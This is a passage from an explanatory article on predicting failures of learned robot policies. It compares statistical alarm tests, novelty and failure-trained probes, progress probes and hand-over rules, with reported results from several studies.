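Let $\bar C$ be the limit, $\hat C$ the average cost in $n$ new trials, and $\tau = \max(\hat C - \bar C,\ 0)$ the excess. If the policy really does no worse in the new setting than in training, the probability $p$ of an average cost at least this high satisfies

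$$p \leq e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

For the mugs, the limit was 0.1, with 99% confidence. Suppose the arm now fails in 5 of 10 trials. The excess is 0.4, so $p$ is at most $e^{-3.2}$, or about 0.04. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the alarm goes off. With four failures, the bound on $p$ would be 0.17 and there would be no alarm.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more trials. By the same calculation, it takes about 40 trials if the arm fails 30% of the time and 150 if it fails 20% of the time. The test also misses any deterioration that stays below the limit, so if the arm's true failure rate in training was 3%, a rise to 9% would normally go unnoticed.

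When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the test raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and three on a real arm. They also trained a drone to fly between obstacles, with a penalty that increased as it got closer to one. In one simulation, they changed the number of obstacles in a way that hardly affected the average penalty. Two detectors that use the policy's confidence in its choice of manoeuvre raised alarms in 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while Farid and colleagues' test did so in 0.1%.

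Their test can also detect changes that the policy can't observe. The drone's policy received only a depth image, which doesn't show wind, but a fan blowing at about 5 metres per second worsened the drone's performance enough to trigger an alarm. Real courses with narrower gaps between obstacles were harder to detect, and ten flights were not enough to trigger one.

The method judges a setting rather than a single state. Its limit covers the training source, including environments the policy never saw, so ordinary failures in new mazes from the same generator wouldn't normally trigger the method. It also needs trials, because it measures failure instead of predicting it. That is acceptable for a robot that can drop a few bowls, but not for a car whose first failure may be a collision. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted performance in place of measured performance, so that the robot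 doesn't have to fail first.

### Learning from successes

A predictor that works during a run needs some information about what failure looks like. Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, and no collection will cover every way a robot can fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only successful runs. Its method, FAIL-Detect, is for robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations.

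Among several scores tested, a new one called logpZO worked best. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into lists of numbers that follow a standard bell curve. If a new observation produces a list $z$ with numbers unusually far from zero, the observation is probably unlike those from successful runs, so the score is $\lVert z \rVert^2$.

The alarm threshold changes during the run because some parts of a task vary more than others. At time $t$ it is

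$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score at that time in successful runs and $h_t$ is a margin. Engineers set the margin by conformal calibration on successful runs kept aside, which limits false alarms over a whole run as long as the conditions stay the same.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing at random would get 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot, but these figures use whichever score did best in each case, which engineers couldn't know in advance.

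The results were worse when the real robot started in unfamiliar conditions, such as a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set in normal conditions, some scores flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Xu and colleagues point out that these successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting new thresholds for each condition helped, but this requires successful runs in that condition. FAIL-Detect is still a novelty detector, even though the researchers judge it by the failures it catches.

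### Learning from failures too

*Vision-language-action models* are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Users can ask them for something new at any time, so the assumption that unfamiliar runs will fail is especially unsuitable for them. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a failure predictor on both successes and failures from several tasks, then tests it on other tasks.

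SAFE uses a *probe*, a small network that takes the policy's internal activity as input. The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, scores the activity at each moment from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores as the run goes on. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory. Both need only one label per training run, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a failure began.

The researchers tested three policies in simulation and one of them on a real robot arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In every test, the researchers left some tasks out of the probe's training, including three of the 13 on the real arm. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

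| Score | Simulation, training tasks | Simulation, held-out tasks | Real arm, training tasks | Real arm, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance to nearest stored states | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The other scores also used the failed runs, comparing a state's distance from successful runs with its distance from failed ones. In simulation, they matched SAFE on the training tasks but did worse on the held-out tasks, which suggests that SAFE had learned more about failure in general.

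On the real arm, SAFE lost most of its advantage over chance when the task was new. Gu and colleagues suggest that in some simulations, failures from different tasks produced similar internal activity, often because the arm had begun to move erratically, whereas the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

In one of the simulators, a run ends when the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest. A detector that only measured elapsed time, like the fake detector that reports the step number, would therefore identify failures perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

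For one policy in that simulator, SAFE had already predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot has barely moved by then, so these alarms can't depend on a mistake it has made. They probably reflect how difficult the scene or the instruction is for the policy.

### When the predictor is out of distribution

A failure predictor is itself a learned model, usually with a much narrower training distribution than the policy's. The probe for the real arm learned from at most 600 runs of ten tasks, whereas the policy had learned from a large collection of demonstrations. A state can therefore be within the policy's training distribution but outside the predictor's.

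Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested how quickly failure predictors get worse as tasks become less familiar. They held out single tasks, then combinations of features such as a skill and a type of object, then entire skills, such as pushing buttons. They counted a detection only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent. A language model labelled when each mistake became apparent from videos.

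They train their own probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed run before the mistake. The idea is that later steps teach a probe to recognise a cup already on the floor rather than a grip about to slip. The table shows the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20% or less.

| What is new to the predictor | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis distance |
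|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 68 | 63 | 71 |
| The task | 40 | 40 | 31 |
| The combination of features | 47 | 41 | 22 |
| The skill | 39 | 30 | 16 |

Mahalanobis distance did best on familiar tasks and worst on everything else, so testing only on familiar tasks would have led to choosing the wrong method. On a real robot with one of eight tasks held out, VLA-TuG scored 26 and SAFE-LSTM 25, barely better than random alarms.

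The guarantees on error rates can also fail or be unavailable. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on the training tasks, and in three of five test settings it raised more false alarms on new tasks than the threshold was supposed to allow. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures, and their procedure returns no threshold if the calibration data can't support both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits.

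When the procedure returned a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for two older procedures. This comparison favours the new procedure, because the older ones always return a threshold, so their figures include the experiments in which the new one returned none. Getting no threshold is still useful, because engineers then learn before deployment that the predictor isn't good enough for what they want.

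Limits on the rates of caught failures and false alarms also guarantee a minimum share of real alarms, but this minimum falls as failures become rarer. For example, a predictor might catch at least 60% of failures and raise false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. At least 75% of its alarms are then real if half of all runs fail, but the minimum drops to 14% if only 5% fail.

Another remedy is to train the predictor on more varied runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add irrelevant objects to the scene, reword the instructions and run the policy again. They use these runs both to train a SAFE-style probe and to set its thresholds. They tested the method on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

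Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The extra runs raised it from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so even the improved probe did worse than that for the first policy. The probes' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, and a well-chosen setting should do better. The approach also depends on engineers guessing roughly what will change.

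### Progress towards what?

A stalled task is a sign of failure that doesn't require examples of failure. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* uses a very simple probe, a weighted sum of the internal activity of a policy called π0.5. The probe learns from successful demonstrations to estimate the fraction of the task's time that remains. If $\hat p_t$ is this estimate at step $t$ and $\bar T$ the usual length of the task, the score is

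$$V_t = \hat p_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps. After 60 steps, 40% of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, the score is 0.35, and the robot has probably stopped making progress.

The tests used six simulated tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase. Partway through a run, the researchers disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, a change of colour or a black patch. In one test, all the detectors were trained on three tasks and tested on the other three. In another, the two versions of SAFE were trained on two kinds of disturbance and tested on the other two, while the progress probe was not trained on any disturbance. The table shows the AUROC for whole runs.

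| Detector | Held-out tasks | Held-out disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | not tested |

SAFE-MLP did better than the progress probe when the task was new but the kind of disturbance was familiar. The probe did better when the disturbance was new, perhaps because very different disturbances can stall a task in the same way. But the tests treat disturbed runs as the ones to detect and assume that the policy stops making progress in them. They don't show whether the probe would avoid flagging a disturbed run in which the robot was still making progress.

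In maze 1,002, where the mouse goes back and forth in a dead end, a progress score could detect the failure that a dynamics model can't. But the score depends on tasks having a usual length. If most mazes take 100 moves and one takes 200, a perfect mouse would have finished only 30% of the long maze after 60 moves. Its score would be 0.3, almost the same as the stalled robot's.

A robot can also make progress towards the wrong goal. In ten runs of a task in which the robot puts a named fruit on a plate, the researchers left the scene unchanged but named a different fruit. The robot reached for the original fruit every time. In a separate test with recorded demonstrations, changing the named object hardly affected the progress probe's estimates. The probe would therefore probably indicate normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit. The robot's error resembles that of the CoinRun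 agent that ran past the coin.

The researchers trained another probe on deeper activity, using examples with swapped instructions labelled as having made no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variation in progress on normal runs, compared with 95% for the original. They used the original for detection. A predictor trained on failures might also detect the wrong-fruit mistake, but only if its training data included such mistakes labelled as failures.

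### Adding a novelty score

Since a failure predictor is least reliable in unfamiliar states, engineers can pair it with a novelty score. Most existing methods of this kind combine a novelty score with a measure of how uncertain or inconsistent the planned actions are. Römer and colleagues score the observations with random network distillation and the planned actions with entropy. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distance in the policy's last layer with a check on whether successive plans agree, and it also needs no failure data.

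How engineers combine the scores strongly affects both how many failures they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of failures, each raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, and make their errors independently. If the alarm sounds when either detector fires, it would catch 96% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. If it sounds only when both fire, it would catch 64%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. In practice the detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, so combining them would change the rates less.

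With a predictor trained on failures, the novelty score can be used to decide when to trust the predictor. A high failure score would call for a fallback even in a familiar state. A low one would be reassuring only if the state resembled the predictor's training data, so the novelty score should measure distance from that data rather than from the policy's. If the failure score is low but the state is unfamiliar, the robot could slow down or ask a human to watch.

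This brings back some of the needless alarms that direct prediction was meant to avoid, because every new task may look unfamiliar to the predictor. A mild fallback makes these alarms less disruptive. The pairing would also miss the wrong-fruit error if the scene is familiar and the robot moves normally, because both scores would be low.

### Deciding when to hand over

A score still has to be turned into a decision, such as whether to hand control to an expert. Danesh and colleagues compared rules for making this decision on the benchmark YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control") and found that none was consistently best. Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of its 19 environments, which include grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot arms.

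Handing control to the expert at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's confidence in its actions significantly outperformed the novelty detector, Deep-SVDD, in 10 of the 19 environments. The benchmark tested only one kind of novelty detector, so this result doesn't show that all of them do worse. Its experts were programs, which are always available and never need time to understand the situation, unlike a human who has to take over a car.

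Danesh and colleagues then looked for the weak point and found that the procedure for choosing a method and threshold was mostly adequate, since choosing with full knowledge of the test conditions seldom helped much. Rules learned by a network with access to the expert and the test conditions did much better in 10 of the 19, which suggests that a threshold on a single score is often too simple. A good rule may need to depend on whether the expert can still help and when the agent can safely take back control.

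In 15 of the 19 environments, the learned rules worked better when they received the raw observation and not just the agent's internal activity or action probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. SAFE's results with internal activity are more encouraging, possibly because vision-language-action models start from networks trained on large collections of images and text. Such a network may represent a dropped cup even if the robot's own training never required it, whereas a small game-playing network may not represent the coin at all.
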